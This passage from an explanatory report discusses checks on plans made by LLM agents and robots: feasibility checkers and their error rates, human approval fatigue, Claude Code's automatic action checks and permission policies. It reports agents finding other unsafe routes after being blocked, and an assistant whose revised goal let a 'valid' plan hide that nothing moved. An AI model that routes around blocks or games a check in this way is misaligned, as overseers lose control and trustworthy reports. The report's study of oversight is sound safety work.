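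The rules in these tests covered harm, privacy and hazardous areas, but not battery charge or the weight a floor can bear. The same two stages could work for such limits if the map included the relevant quantities, but that is untested. Ravichandran and colleagues say that temporal logic may not suit cases where safety depends on how the robot's body moves.

### Explaining why no plan works

According to Gao and colleagues, the right response to a rejected plan depends on why it was rejected. The agent should repair a plan that breaks a rule, replan if the plan is infeasible, and look again or ask the user if information was missing.

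*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, May 2026) presents a production-planning assistant that explains why a request is infeasible. The assistant starts from a database of what each machine can do. A solver searches for a plan and, if none exists, returns a small set of conflicting constraints. Language models then explain the conflict in plain words and propose a change. A person must confirm the goal before planning starts and approve any change to the database, whether it responds to an infeasible request or a broken machine.

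In one case, a user asked for a drilling depth of 2 mm at station 15. The assistant explained that the drill could only work between 5 and 10 mm, and that the station number did not match the equipment. It proposed drilling to 5 mm. That would meet the solver's constraints but change the product, so the person who approves it has to know what the hole is for.

The second conflict shows a subtler risk. The conveyor could take the part to station 7, but in two of five runs the assistant proposed station 3, where the part already was. The solver then found a valid plan that did not move the part. An approval screen that reported only "feasible plan found" would have hidden this, so approval screens should show the original goal next to the revised one.

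Across 23 test cases, the assistant fully answered nine of ten questions about the machines, explained all four feasible plans correctly, and gave fully satisfactory explanations for three of four infeasible requests. The other five cases called for changing the database, and in all of them the approved changes led to a plan. For instance, when told that the conveyor was defective, the assistant removed it from the database and planned with other machines. The tests used one laboratory production line and did not involve ordinary factory staff, so they show that the design can work but give little idea of how often it would.

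### What a checker's errors cost

Even a good checker accepts some infeasible plans and rejects some sound ones. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 plans are infeasible, and that a checker catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It rejects 270 infeasible plans and 35 sound plans, or 305 in total. It accepts the other 695, of which 30 are infeasible. The table shows the same checker's results when fewer of the plans are infeasible.

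| Infeasible plans per 1,000 | Accepted | Infeasible among the accepted | Rejected | Sound among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 695 | 30 (4.3%) | 305 | 35 (11%) |
| 100 | 865 | 10 (1.2%) | 135 | 45 (33%) |
| 20 | 933 | 2 (0.2%) | 67 | 49 (73%) |

As planners improve, rejections become less trustworthy. If *p* is the share of infeasible plans, correct and mistaken rejections are equally common when

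0.9*p* = 0.05(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* ≈ 5.3%. Below that, most rejections are mistakes, and staff may start to overrule them all.

The checker can still be worth using. With 20 infeasible plans, it prevents 18 failures but needlessly rejects 49 sound plans, so it does more good than harm if a failure is more than about 2.7 times as bad as a needless rejection. A flooded field or a collapsed floor probably meets that threshold, but a badly ordered shopping list probably doesn't. Requiring a larger margin catches more infeasible plans but also rejects more sound ones, so the owner of a limit has to weigh failures against needless rejections.

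When failures are rare, a low rate of false alarms matters a lot. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's figures for the automatic check in Claude Code, its programming agent. The check missed 17% of actions that went beyond the user's request and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. If 20 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, a check with those rates would block about 17 of them and only four safe ones. It would miss three or four dangerous actions, compared with two for the checker in the table, but about four in five of its warnings would be right.

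### Cost, delay and limits nobody wrote down

Checks take money and time. Soteria more than doubled Claude's cost per airline task, partly because the agent wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On file and document tasks, the cost fell by more than half because the plan prevented wasted steps. Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks. An organisation can also save money by running arithmetic checks on every plan and slow simulations only on plans with small margins or irreversible steps.

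Blocking actions can also stop useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Soteria's better results suggest that a blocked agent needs a safe alternative. The evidence is thin, however, and the review gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest certainty rating.

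McCarthy raised a more basic objection, that no list of conditions is complete. The limits on the list can also be wrong. On one benchmark in the same review, language models translated requests into PDDL with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. He et al. checked their rules by hand, but still found wrong and missing ones when they audited their results.

People therefore have to review the rules, and measurements can expose some of the omissions. On the farm, the meter can reveal an unlisted leak if the leak affects the amount of water drawn.

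### Approval by habit

Organisations often rely on a person's approval to catch what the programs miss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to take individual actions. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

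Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. But neither point easily explains the decline during a session. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), people also approve requests carelessly because the requests show commands instead of their effects. For a physical plan, an approver learns less from "run pump 2 for 70 minutes" than from "leaves 30 m³ above the fire reserve".

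Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a tiring reviewer with the formula

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is how many the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. In a simulation with 125 deliberately difficult actions, sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. The result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, and Anthropic's testers were far less reliable than this even when fresh, but it shows how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe.

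Standing rules could reduce the number of approval requests, but they may also weaken oversight. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent and let some of them set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance. Those people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the user's request than the group that decided on each action individually. Physical limits make firmer rules possible, such as sending a plan to an engineer only if its margin is below 10% or it contains an irreversible step. The 10% threshold is a proposal, and each organisation would have to set its own.

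People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to single actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. But many of those rejections may come from preferring another approach rather than spotting a fault. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on everyday tasks and found that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Letting people edit the plans helped when a plan was flawed but made some plans worse. People are therefore better suited to deciding whether they want a plan than whether it fits the limits, which a program can calculate first.

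### Feasible plans that do harm

A plan for a robot to block an emergency exit would pass a feasibility check if the robot had enough charge and a clear path. Most of the harmful requests in the RoboGuard tests were feasible in this sense. An organisation therefore needs separate rules about harm and permission, and should not treat passing a feasibility check as permission to act. The check for harm should come first, because a checker that explains how to repair an infeasible plan could help someone make a harmful one work.

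The two kinds of check can share the same stopping points and the same readable plan, but different people need to be responsible for them. A maintenance engineer who knows how much water a pump can deliver may have no authority to decide whose fields go without water.

### Standards and official guidance

Robot standards already set some of the limits a checker would need. Gao and colleagues list ISO 10218, revised in 2025, for industrial robots, ISO/TS 15066 for robots that work alongside people, and ISO 13482 for personal-care robots. ISO/TS 15066, for example, covers how far a robot must stay from a person, given how fast both move and how long the robot takes to stop. Conformity depends on the whole installed system, so a new plan for a robot arm is not acceptable just because the arm is certified. A robot could also meet every speed and contact limit and still run out of charge halfway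 through a job.

In December 2025, the NSA announced joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems from nine government agencies in seven countries (NSA, 2025). CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such systems. The guidance is not law. A water company that followed it could let a language model propose a pumping schedule and explain a rejection, but an engineer or a conventional program would decide whether the schedule was safe.
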